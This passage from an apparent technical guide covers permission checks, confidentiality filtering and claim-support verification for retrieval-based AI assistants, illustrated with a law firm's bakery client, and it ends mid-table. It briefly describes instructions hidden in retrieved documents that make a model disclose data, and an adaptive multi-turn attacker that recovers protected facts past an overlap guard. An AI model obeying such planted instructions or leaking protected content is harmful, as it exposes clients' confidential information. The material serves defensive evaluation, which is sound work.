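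The 0.2% figure reflects the bugs that Budigi and Sirigiri chose to simulate, so it doesn't show how often real systems leak. They also simulated the split design with separate PostgreSQL tables instead of a specialised search database. Their claim that nobody can forget the filter in the unified design is overstated, because the tenant restriction in the query they print is an ordinary condition that a programmer has to include. PostgreSQL's row-level security is safer because it attaches the condition to the table, so the database adds it to ordinary users' queries automatically.

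Putting everything in one query also doesn't guarantee good recall. Budigi and Sirigiri used the search extension pgvector 0.6.0, which can apply such conditions after its approximate index has picked the candidates. This brings back the problem of filtering afterwards. They did not report recall, so a deployer that copies their design should measure it.

A different approach is to build a separate index for each role, containing only what that role may read. Searches are fast and need no filter, but the system must store a copy of each shared document for every role that can read it. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, found that this multiplied storage by 5 to 15 across three datasets with 64 to 87 roles. They propose dividing the store into blocks according to which roles may read them, then copying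 or merging blocks within a storage budget. With a budget of 10% extra storage, their method found at least 99% of the correct results on a million numerical image descriptions. Searching a single index and filtering the results afterwards found 90 to 93% when the query was unlike anything the role could read.

Filtering results after the search works well for people with broad access. Han and colleagues switch to it when a query may draw on more than 80% of the store. A managing partner who may read 90% of the firm's documents would lose only one result in ten on average. But forbidden text still reaches the software that does the filtering, and perhaps its logs, so Microsoft advises against this method.

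### When several people will read the answer

A permission check on the person asking is not enough if other people will read the answer. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, propose that an assistant use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie have these rights:

| Document | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
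|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Letters about late deliveries | Yes | No | Yes |
| Internal memo on legal strategy | Yes | No | No |

If Alice asks for a draft email to Charlie, the assistant may use the contract and the two letters. If she adds Bob as a recipient, it may use only the contract, because Bob cannot read the letters. An ordinary permission check would allow all three documents in both cases, because Alice can read them all. The same rule applies when an assistant helps edit a shared document, with everyone who has read access treated as a recipient.

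Applied strictly, the rule would make the assistant useless for many emails to clients. The bakery's owner is probably not on any of the firm's access control lists, even for the bakery's own contract. Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception when Alice reviews the draft before sending it. The assistant can then ask for her explicit consent to use a document that a recipient is not allowed to read. If it sends emails without review, it has to leave the document out. Consent is a sensible solution for lawyers, who often have to decide what to disclose, but the request should name the document and the recipient. A lawyer who gets a vague warning with every email will soon dismiss it without reading it. The firm could reduce the number of requests by recording which documents each client may read.

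### Permissions for fine-tuned models

Some deployers fine-tune a model, continuing its training on their own documents so that it learns their vocabulary and style. A search filter cannot control what the model learns this way, because the training changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and leaves no separate chunk of text to withhold from an unauthorized user.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore extend their rule to training. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. If the firm trains a model on the contract and the letters in the table, Alice and Charlie may use it but Bob may not. If the firm also includes the strategy memo, only Alice may use the model. To let all three use a model, the firm must train it only on the contract.

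Each extra document can reduce the number of people who may use the model, so the deployer has to choose the documents and the users together. Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a graph problem. They draw a line between each document and each person or group that may read it, then look for a set of documents and a set of readers in which every document is linked to every reader. Finding the combination with the most lines is too slow for large organisations, so they use a shortcut. For each access control list in the store, their program collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds any other readers who may read all of those documents. It keeps the combination with the most lines.

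Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on company documents. Microsoft says the service automatically checks that the people who can use a model match those who can read its training data. The service trains on a snapshot of the documents, and according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the snapshot does not change when the originals do, so the deployer may have to retrain the model. The originals' data loss prevention policies don't apply to the snapshot either.

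In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) try to serve people with different access rights from a single model. They divide the training data into security domains, each containing records with the same access requirements. For each domain, they train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model, which stays unchanged. When someone asks a question, the software activates only the adapters for domains that person may access.

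This is straightforward for a user with access to one domain. For users with several, Jayaraman and colleagues tried running the adapters together and averaging their effects, merging the adapters' weights in advance, and training a new adapter on each combination of domains. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small, older models. To see whether the domains stayed separate, they measured how much accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell when they activated the wrong adapters. On a set of factual questions, with Llama and two domains per user, it fell by 0.20 with averaging, 0.18 with merging and 0.59 with a new adapter for each combination. The drops with averaging and merging were small largely because the adapters interfered with each other, which made the model less accurate even for people entitled to the data.

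Training an adapter for each combination therefore worked best, but ten domains can form 1,023 combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has trouble with more than a handful of domains. A law firm would need a domain for nearly every client.

They also designed an audit in which someone asks the same question as two users with no domains in common and compares the responses. In most tests, a statistical analysis could identify the active domain almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the software switches adapters correctly, but the audit would not reveal that somebody had put a confidential document in the wrong domain before training.

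Other researchers have sought more flexible designs. *AC-LoRA* selects the adapters that best match the question from those the user may access. *PermDoRA* (2026) combines the permitted adapters into one, but offers no formal guarantee of privacy. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes steering a model's internal activity toward answers the user may receive, without further training. It justifies this by arguing that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general ability inside a model. If so, the steered model still contains the forbidden knowledge, and only a statistical check keeps that knowledge out of its answers.

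The law firm's simpler option is to fine-tune the model on templates that everyone may read, and to retrieve client documents when needed. The firm can then withdraw someone's access to a file without retraining the model.

### Caches, conversation memory and refusals

A cache can expose chunks to the wrong user even when the search works correctly. Many assistants save money by caching answers and reusing them when someone repeats a question. If the cache compares only the wording of questions, an answer written for a partner could go to a junior lawyer with fewer rights. The software can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each user, or by recording which chunks went into each answer and checking the new user's rights to all of them.

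Conversation memory can also expose data after a user loses access to it. Suppose the junior lawyer discusses the bakery's amendment with the assistant on Monday and leaves the matter on Tuesday. On Wednesday the old conversation still contains the amendment, and the model can answer from it without a new search. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again at every turn and storing each tenant's conversations separately. The check should cover the assistant's earlier answers as well as the retrieved chunks, since an answer may paraphrase a document that the user can no longer open. Some assistants replace long conversations with summaries, which need a record of their sources so that the system can check them too.

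A refusal can reveal confidential information. If the assistant tells a junior lawyer "You do not have permission to open the settlement with the flour supplier", the lawyer learns that there was a settlement. The reply should be the same as if the document did not exist, for example "I found nothing about this in the documents you can open". Titles, result counts and suggested searches need the same filter as the text of the documents.

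This creates a different risk, because the junior lawyer may mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. The assistant can reduce that risk by stating with every answer that it searched only documents the user may open. The notice should appear even when the filter removed nothing, because showing it only after a removal would reveal that a hidden document exists.

### Oversharing

All these checks depend on correct access control lists. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's documents and emails, is designed to show people only what they already have permission to view. But many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended, as John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. Companies share sites with the whole staff, create public links and leave group memberships unreviewed for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing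 one of the most common risks in introducing Copilot. Oversharing differs from the code error that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in February 2026, because the permission check works as designed when oversharing occurs.

Before AI assistants, excessive permissions did less harm because few people had time to look through thousands of folders. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security software for AI agents, told John that companies had relied on this inconvenience to deter curious employees. An assistant removes that inconvenience. If someone at the law firm had saved the flour supplier's settlement on a site open to all staff, the junior lawyer would probably never have found it alone, but the assistant could quote it when asked an ordinary question about the bakery's contract.

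*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. Of those, 73% cited the risk that it would reveal internal confidential information. CoreView, which conducted the survey, sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it has an interest in such findings. The survey measured concern and did not record how often Copilot had exposed data.

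The remedy is to correct the permissions before turning the assistant on. Microsoft provides tools that help administrators assess SharePoint content, group it and introduce Copilot to those groups in stages. The law firm could begin with sites and links open to everyone, then ask the person responsible for each matter to confirm who should have access. It could also search from an ordinary employee's account for words such as "salary", "settlement" and "redundancy". Until the firm has finished, it can limit the assistant to the document collections it has already reviewed.

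## Filtering confidential content out of answers

Even when every access list is correct, the law firm's assistant can disclose something it shouldn't. The junior lawyer is allowed to read the bakery's file, including a note of a phone call in which the owner told the firm the most she would pay to get out of the contract. If the junior lawyer asks for a draft email to the flour supplier about the late deliveries, the search may properly return that note, and the model may put the figure in the email. The supplier would then know how much to ask for. A filter on the finished draft can catch this.

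An answer can also reveal something that none of its sources reveals alone. Suppose anyone at the firm may open the meeting-room calendar, which shows that the heads of two companies are visiting on Thursday, and the list of new matters, which shows that one of those companies has just hired the firm's merger specialists. A filter that checks each fact separately will pass an answer containing both, from which a reader could infer that a takeover is probably coming.

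Users may read some other texts but not republish them. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of subscribers who may search a licensed collection but should not receive whole chapters from it. Only 16 of the papers covered leaks through an authorised user. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that instructions hidden in a retrieved document can also make a model disclose information, which is another reason to inspect the finished answer.

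### What the filter protects

Bodea and colleagues distinguish private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information, which someone shares on the understanding that the recipient will keep it secret. A regulated office holds a lot of both, and the damage from a leak depends on which kind leaks.

| Protected class | Example at the law firm | What a disclosure can cause |
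|---|---|---|
| Personal and health data | The bakery owner's illness | Harm to her, and a breach of privacy law |
| Privileged legal material | The firm's advice on ending the contract | Loss of the right to keep the advice out of court |
| Inside information | A client's unannounced takeover | Illegal share trading |
| Trade secrets | The bakery's recipes | Loss of legal protection, which depends on secrecy |

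Deployers usually have more kinds of confidential content to add. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also counts passwords, unfinished drafts and office gossip as sensitive workplace content.

### Patterns and names

Suppose the draft email to the supplier contains this sentence:

> Joan Petrie (555-0142) starts chemotherapy in March and would pay $40,000 to end the contract.

The model based it on the note of the phone call, which reads: "Client begins chemo in March. Would go as high as $40,000 to get out."

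The simplest data loss prevention (DLP) software searches the draft for patterns. A pattern for phone numbers matches 555-0142. A pattern for dollar amounts matches $40,000 but misses "forty thousand dollars". It also matches every price in the firm's correspondence, so the firm could hardly block every draft that matches. The illness has no fixed format, and a list of medical terms would catch "chemotherapy" but miss "her treatment at the cancer centre".

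Named-entity recognition uses a model trained to find names of people and organisations, and often dates and amounts too. It would find Petrie, March and the $40,000. If the software redacts everything that the two filters find, the supplier reads:

> NAME (PHONE) starts chemotherapy in DATE and would pay AMOUNT to end the contract.

The filters removed the identifiers, but most of the confidential information still reaches the supplier. The supplier knows whose lawyers are writing, so it knows who NAME is, and it also learns that she is ill and willing to pay.

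Filters of this kind have a modest record even at removing identifiers. In the survey, only half of the papers that chiefly measured leaked identifiers reported a net improvement, compared with at least 94% of the papers on access control, on detecting misuse of a document collection and on resisting tampering. The figure for identifiers is rough because it comes from just six papers. Performance can also vary by language. One system used a judge to stop questions designed to extract personal data before they reached the assistant. It blocked them in English, but 7.5% still leaked personal data in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

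### Labels on documents

A sensitivity label is a tag on a file or email, such as "Confidential", that other software can read. A label-based rule depends on the source of a sentence rather than its wording. If the firm has labelled the phone note "Privileged" and keeps privileged documents out of drafts to outsiders, the model never receives the note and so cannot write the sentence. Microsoft's version for Copilot is blunter because it excludes documents with a given label from all of Copilot's processing. The junior lawyer then couldn't use the assistant to prepare for the negotiation either.

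A label has no effect on its own. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check that a DLP rule for Copilot reads the label, and warns that citations, titles and files uploaded with a prompt can still leak. Redmond (2026) found in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* that new rules can take days to take effect. A rule that looks for labels will also pass unlabelled documents. Microsoft plans a control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of its Cowork assistant's answers if its software has already classified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release.

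The label also has to carry over to new documents. Since July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) tested this with a fictional acquisition, and the resulting Word report was automatically labeled "Highly Confidential". A later rule can then stop the report from leaving the company. However, because the inherited label depends on the sources, even a harmless summary of a secret file is restricted like the file itself.

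A firm with millions of unlabelled documents could have a language model label them. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 105 synthetic clinic documents, using six models from the GPT-5.4 and Claude families. The models assigned the right level of sensitivity to 78 to 86% of the documents. They did much worse at listing which roles may read each document, getting 23 to 80% of the lists right. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model on sensitivity levels but the least accurate on roles.

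A model can tell from a record that it concerns a patient's HIV treatment, but not which staff the clinic has decided to trust with it. When each model labeled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions changed from one run to another. The researchers had only one person's labels to compare with, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, but that doesn't explain why a model's labels changed between runs. They suggest that a model could draft the description of a document and an accountable person could approve the list of readers, but they have not tested this yet.

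### The Copilot error of early 2026

Label-based rules can fail even when the deployer has set everything up correctly. On 21 January 2026, Microsoft's customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential, despite DLP rules that excluded them. In a service advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed the problem to a code error that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

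The same article shows what the rule should do. Its author sent a confidential email about a fictitious Project Bunny and then asked Copilot about the project. With the fix in place, Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That reply is acceptable for the person who wrote the email, but it would confirm to anyone else that Project Bunny exists.

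Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the error gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. The affected emails were the users' own, so the permission check had worked. But companies use confidentiality rules because permission checks don't stop users from sharing what they read. A user can paste Copilot's summary of a confidential email into a report for people who should never see it, perhaps without noticing which sentences came from the email.

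Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder. A deployer can run the test itself by putting a labelled message with an invented project name in every folder and asking the assistant about each one.

### Overlap with protected text

An overlap filter compares the draft with the documents it protects. It takes every run of, say, eight consecutive words in each document and looks for those runs in the draft. The sentence about Petrie shares at most two consecutive words with the note of the phone call, so it passes.

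Liu and colleagues measured how much gets through in this way. They loaded 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers into a RAG system and wrote three questions about hidden facts for each. Where the policy forbade quotation, unprotected models copied passages of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 64 to 89% of cases. A guard that removed eight-word matches cut this to 0%. The researchers then had a program act as an attacker, asking up to three questions and adapting each to the previous replies, including refusals and redactions. With the guard running, the program recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B.

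After the first question, the attacker had recovered only 3.3%, so a test with one question would have made the guard look almost perfect. The guard did help with another model, Phi-4-14B, where people who judged the answers found substantial recovery of the content in 38.9% of cases with the guard and 66.7% without it. All the models were small, and newer ones may behave differently, but an overlap filter is unlikely to work better on a model that paraphrases more fluently. The junior lawyer isn't attacking the assistant, but it still paraphrases because that is how it normally writes.

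An overlap filter suits licensed commentary, where the firm must not reproduce the wording. For secrets, a deployer needs to know whether the facts leak. Only 21 of the 118 papers in the survey chiefly measured whether protected content reached the user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. Most of the others measured whether the system blocked access, resisted tampering or left evidence of misuse.

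The tests were also easy. The most popular datasets consist of general-knowledge questions that contain little to leak. In 51 papers the attacker could send one query, and in 11 the attacker could send several and adapt them to the replies. Liu and colleagues think the easy tests help explain why 92% of the papers report that their method improved protection. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim that its product "protects" documents without knowing what the vendor counted as a leak.

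### Contextual integrity

Filters that check for patterns, names or overlap give the same result regardless of who will read the sentence. But a partner planning the negotiation needs to know Petrie's limit, which must be kept from the supplier. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, explains the difference. Under this theory, a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. It describes each disclosure by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the "transmission principle". This principle sets the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence, with consent or for a particular purpose.

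Applied to the two secrets in the sample sentence, the theory might give these results.

| Recipient and purpose | Petrie's illness | Her $40,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, to plan the negotiation | Only if it affects the timing | Disclose |
| Supplier, to complain about late deliveries | Withhold | Withhold |
| Supplier, to make an offer that Petrie has approved | Withhold | Disclose |
| Court, to request a later hearing | Disclose with her consent | Withhold |

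Fu and colleagues based their benchmark, CI-Work, on this theory. It has 125 tasks in which an assistant searches simulated emails, chats and meeting records and then writes to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague, another department or an outsider. In the standard version, the search returns four facts that the message needs and four that the recipient should not receive. GPT-5.2 judges which facts the message reveals. The table gives the average results for four of the nine models, all of which have since been superseded.

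| Model | Messages that revealed a forbidden fact | Forbidden facts revealed | Needed facts conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Models that conveyed more tended to leak more (a moderate correlation of 0.40). Small differences between models are weak evidence, because the judge agreed with human reviewers on only 83 to 91% of the labels the reviewers checked.

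Users made the leaks worse without intending to. When the request to GPT-5 listed relevant sources to consult, the violation rate nearly doubled. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 conveyed more of the needed facts but also leaked more of the forbidden ones.

### An LLM judge with a disclosure rule

Instructing GPT-5 to protect sensitive information reduced leaks in CI-Work but did not eliminate them. Without such an instruction, 27.8% of its messages contained forbidden information. The rate fell to 21.3% with a general instruction to withhold sensitive information, and to 22.1% with an instruction to consider the sender's and recipient's roles and whether each fact was suitable to share.

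A separate judge has an easier task because it only has to assess the disclosure, not write a useful email as well. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, in which models often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a question directly. That is some reason to expect the same model to be more careful as a judge than as a writer.

The judge needs a written rule. *Capable but Careless* (2026) contains one that a deployer could adapt, although it was meant for the assistant to check its own work. It requires every detail to be necessary for the request and appropriate for the recipient, and it bars anything from a private note or unrelated file unless the user named that source. The sentence about Petrie fails all three tests. The supplier doesn't need her phone number to discuss late deliveries, the other side shouldn't see her limit, and both come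 from a note that the junior lawyer never mentioned. The judge can return the draft with these reasons, and the model can write instead that the firm's client would like to discuss the future of the contract.

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) tested an automated judge that applies actual law. KNOX is a system for examining AI agents before release, in which a monitor checks each action before it runs. For privacy, the monitor describes the disclosure in the five terms of contextual integrity. If a hospital's assistant sends a patient's lab results to an insurer, the five terms are hospital assistant, insurer, patient, lab results and payment. The judge, a language model called Qwen3.5-9B, then decides whether the disclosure complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or HIPAA, the US law on health information. Replacing the insurer with a marketing company changes which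 provision applies and therefore the outcome. If the judge finds that neither law applies, a person has to check.

The test used 75 compliant and 75 non-compliant disclosures, with three different models acting as the assistant.

| Model acting as the assistant | Non-compliant disclosures blocked | Compliant disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |
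| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |

Duddu and colleagues used the same judge throughout but scored only the cases in which the assistant sent the data. Each percentage may therefore rest on fewer than 75 disclosures, and the disclosures may differ between assistants. If an office had 9,900 acceptable answers to send, false-block rates of 4 to 10% would stop between 396 and 990 of them.

Results on real disputes are much worse. Thornton and colleagues gave their models 214 disclosures from HIPAA court cases, each with its five-part description and the story of the case. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the court's ruling on 87.8% of them. But the law prohibited only 20 of the 214 disclosures, and the model permitted 11 of those, which makes it a poor filter even allowing for the small number.

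The facts make the answer plainer in KNOX than in the court cases. KNOX's compliant and non-compliant versions of a disclosure differed only in whether the recipient was permitted and whether the person had consented, while court cases tend to involve facts or rules that two sides read differently. The judge seems to do well when someone has already established who the recipient is and what the person agreed to, and the law firm can often supply that from its own records. A fixed rule can look up whether the recipient is on the other side of a dispute and whether the client has approved an offer, then pass both facts to the judge.

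Models also seem better at sharing information with the right person than at withholding it from the wrong one. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), four models played people who held others' social security numbers, bank details and home addresses. They gave the information to the rightful recipient in every conversation with that person, but in another kind of scenario they also gave it to the wrong person. A deployer testing a judge should therefore include plenty of improper requests that resemble proper ones.

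### What redaction costs

Filters that remove more content can make answers less useful. One method surveyed by Liu and colleagues discarded retrieved passages according to how closely they matched the question, so that the model had less to quote. It reduced copying, but the overlap between the assistant's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.39 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another method in the survey replaced names and other identifying details in the documents. It lost up to 35% of the correct search results and still had leakage rates of 0.17 on a set of medical conversations and 0.33 on emails from the energy company Enron.

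In CI-Work, instructions to be careful removed a modest share of the leaks, but GPT-5 also conveyed fewer of the needed facts. The proportion fell from 93.0% to 81.0% with the general instruction and to 84.9% with the more specific one. In the bakery example, one of the lost facts could be the date of the fourth late delivery, and the complaint is weaker without it. Redaction can also remove the words that support a claim.

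The firm can limit the drawbacks of filtering by using different settings for different readers. The junior lawyer has to know who Joan Petrie is, so the filter should leave her name in internal answers. If the firm uses an example from her case in training material, it can replace her name with "Client A" throughout, which is easier to follow than a row of NAMEs. The details may still identify her to anyone who knows the local bakeries.

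For messages to outsiders, revision is usually better than redaction. A supplier who reads that the bakery "would pay AMOUNT" learns that a figure exists and can start guessing. The attacker in the copying test also used visible redactions as clues for its next question. A revised sentence leaves no gap, but the software has to run the filter on it again, because the model may have reworded the secret without removing it.

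## Detecting claims the sources do not support

A support check compares the model's draft with the retrieved documents, one claim at a time, to find statements the documents don't support. When the junior lawyer asks whether the bakery can end its supply contract early, the search returns the contract, the amendment and the letters about late deliveries. Most of the draft will probably follow these documents, but the model may also add a detail from its training data or change "may" to "must", and these unsupported statements read just like the rest.

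### Supported claims and true claims

A claim is supported if it follows from the sources the assistant was given or cites. A supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong, and a model can produce true claims from its training data that the sources do not support. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) therefore labels each claim separately for source and correctness. In its example, a model describing a neighbourhood from a short brief misstated the number of restaurants, which the brief gave as 79, but correctly named the neighbourhood, although the brief did not name it.

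Suppose the bakery's contract requires 30 days' notice and the amendment raised this to 90. The draft might then contain any of these claims.

| Claim in the draft | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "The bakery must give 90 days' notice" (from the amendment) | Yes | Yes |
| "The bakery must give 30 days' notice" (from the contract, when the search missed the amendment) | Yes | No |
| "Flour prices rose last year" (from the model's training data) | No | Yes |
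| "The supplier has admitted fault" (invented) | No | No |

A support check passes the top two claims and flags the bottom two. Flagging the true remark about flour prices is reasonable in a law firm, since the lawyer has no document to confirm it. Passing the outdated notice period is a serious failure, and a better verifier would not prevent it.

### Splitting the draft into claims

In the standard procedure, the software splits the draft into single claims and finds the source passages most likely to be relevant to each one. A verifier, which may be a model or an ordinary program, then decides whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do not address it. Depending on the verdicts, the software delivers the draft, revises it or withholds it.

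Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because the sources may support only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model sometimes left a complex statement whole and accepted it on evidence for only part of it. For example, the sentence "The supplier delivered late four times and admitted each breach" could pass because the letters record the late deliveries, even if they record no admissions.

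Claims that are split too finely lose their context, as *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes. For example, "The bakery may end the contract if it gives 90 days' notice" could become "The bakery may end the contract", which is a different and riskier statement. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each small claim had its own matching evidence. When the evidence was loosely matched or the verdicts on the small claims were unreliable, splitting could make no difference or do harm.

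### How a support score can mislead

Many systems summarise the verdicts in a support score, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Suppose the model's answer about the bakery contains eight claims.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The contract runs for three years | Supported |
| It has 22 months left | Supported |
| The supplier has delivered late four times | Supported |
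| The bakery complained in writing | Supported |
| Repeated late delivery is a ground for ending the contract | Supported |
| The bakery must give notice in writing | Supported |
| The notice period is 90 days | Supported |
| The supplier has no right to fix the problem first | Contradicted |

Seven of the eight claims are supported, so the answer scores 0.875. But if the contract gives the supplier a month to put things right, a bakery that follows the answer will still end the contract unlawfully.

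A threshold on the score would let this answer through. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) proposes delivering a report that scores 0.80 or more, rewriting it between 0.65 and 0.80, and investigating again below that. Deployers should adjust these defaults. The paper also weights claims by their type of evidence, so a value read from a tool counts for more than an inference. With equal weights, the bakery answer would score 7/(7 + ρ), where ρ is a contradiction penalty between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0, the contradicted claim does not affect the score, and the answer gets a 1. In a test on 1,000 short factual claims, setting ρ to 0 raised the average score by about 0.06. Even when ρ is 1, a contradiction counts no more heavily than a claim the sources do not address, which seems too lenient for legal advice.

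Other scoring rules also hide the problem. The prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) gives half credit for partly supported claims, so the score would rise to 0.94 if the verifier rated the eighth claim partly supported. A support score also rewards saying less, since an answer that says only "The contract runs for three years" scores 1. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) corrects for this by also measuring how many of the source's facts the answer states correctly.

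Admitting ignorance can lower an answer's score on a support metric. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied RAGAS, a widely used metric of this kind, to 20 hand-labelled answers. All of them scored below the maximum of 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, partly because RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

A deployer can judge an answer by its worst claim instead of averaging across all its claims. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, compared the two approaches on RAGTruth, a set of generated answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. Scoring each answer by its average sentence gave an AUC of 0.736, and scoring it by its weakest sentence gave 0.814. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen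 bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is chance). The law firm could also list the subjects on which a single failed claim blocks the answer, such as deadlines, amounts and conditions for ending a contract.

### Four kinds of verifier

For names, dates and amounts, a program can look for the value in the source. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a product that looks first for an exact match, then for a similar string, then for a value near an expected label such as "Total:". It also checks that an invoice's items add up to its total. The paper comes from the vendor and its figures are illustrative, but a program that compares strings won't accept an invented number just because it sounds plausible. It will, however, reject "three months" if the source has "90 days", and it may accept "90 days" in a claim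 about something else because that figure appears in the payment clause.

An entailment model is a classifier trained on pairs of texts to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. It takes little compute to run, but a general-purpose one can do badly on specialised text. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) tested a small one on 101 pairs of life-science regulations from different jurisdictions, which could agree, diverge or be silent on the point. The model's macro-F1, an average over the three categories, was 0.233, compared with 0.830 for an LLM judge and 0.511 for a simple comparison of words. It almost never recognised silence, which a support check needs to do because a claim the contract does not address calls for a different response from one it contradicts.

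Some newer classifiers are trained on generated answers with known errors. In Bai, Si and colleagues' *InFi-Check* (2026), two such models identified the type of error with a balanced accuracy of 91 to 92%, compared with 49% for GPT-5. But the training and test data came from the same procedure. On FRANK, an older benchmark, the better of the two models scored 77.2% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%.

LLM judges can follow a written definition of support, but the wording of the prompt makes a large difference. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims. The model made 13 serious errors on 141 claims when prompted directly for a verdict, but five when prompted to restate the claim, quote the source and then compare the two. Most of the 13 errors involved true claims with words such as "can't" or "only", so a judge would need particular care with "has no right to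 fix the problem" in the bakery answer.

Bouke's own method removes the source and watches what changes. A separate language model calculates how probable each sentence of the finished answer is with the documents in its prompt, then without them. For each sentence,

gap = average over its tokens of [log p(token, with documents) − log p(token, without documents)].

A sentence that depends on the documents becomes much less probable without them, while the probability of a sentence from general knowledge barely changes. Removing one passage at a time also suggests which passage a sentence came from. Human annotators judged that the suggested passage fully or partly supported 82.5% of 120 sentences known to have support. The method fails when the model can produce the answer without the documents, because a supported sentence then stays probable without its source. An unsupported sentence on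 the same topic as the documents can also appear to depend on them.

Bouke ran all these methods except value matching on the same sentences. The table gives the AUC for finding the unsupported ones.

| Verifier | RAGTruth (mixed tasks) | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
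| LLM judge (14 billion parameters) | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| Removing the sources | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |

The judge was the most accurate on all three. On RAGTruth, the version of source removal that needed the least computation used about 1/47 as much as the judge, but MiniCheck used only about 1/28 as much and ranked sentences far better than source removal did. Source removal is therefore most useful where no trained fact-checker suits the material. The judge was a modest model by current standards, and a stronger one would probably outperform the other methods by more.

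Verifiers that accept similar shares of claims can still disagree about individual claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two trained models checked 9,226 claims and accepted 51.2% and 52.1% of them, but gave the same verdict on only 74.9%. Verifiers also reject claims that they should accept. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 such rejections. In about 55%, the verifier had the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage did not state a detail, such as an exact count, word for word. In 36%, the search had failed to find the passage.

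### A claim-by-claim audit in cardiology

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had every flag from a support check audited by hand, whereas most tests of such checks treat the verifier's verdict as correct. They wrote 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, and 100 of the questions were about patients from published case reports. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, split the answer into claims and compared each one with five passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the contradicted claims, and the check ran again, with up to three rounds of correction.

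The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, which gave 1,920 final answers. The verifier flagged 606 claims before any correction, and a physician confirmed the genuine errors.

| Result of the audit | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
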